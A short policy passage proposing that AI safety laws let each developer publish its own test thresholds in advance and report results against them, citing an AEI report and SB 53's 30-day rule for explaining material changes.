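A law can require thresholds without choosing them. Each developer could set its own threshold for each important test, publish it before testing, and report every result against it. This would address the objection that legislators would choose bad numbers, or good ones that soon went out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A company that wanted a very lenient threshold would have to defend it in public, and if it later changed the threshold, SB 53's rule on material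 changes would give it 30 days to explain why.
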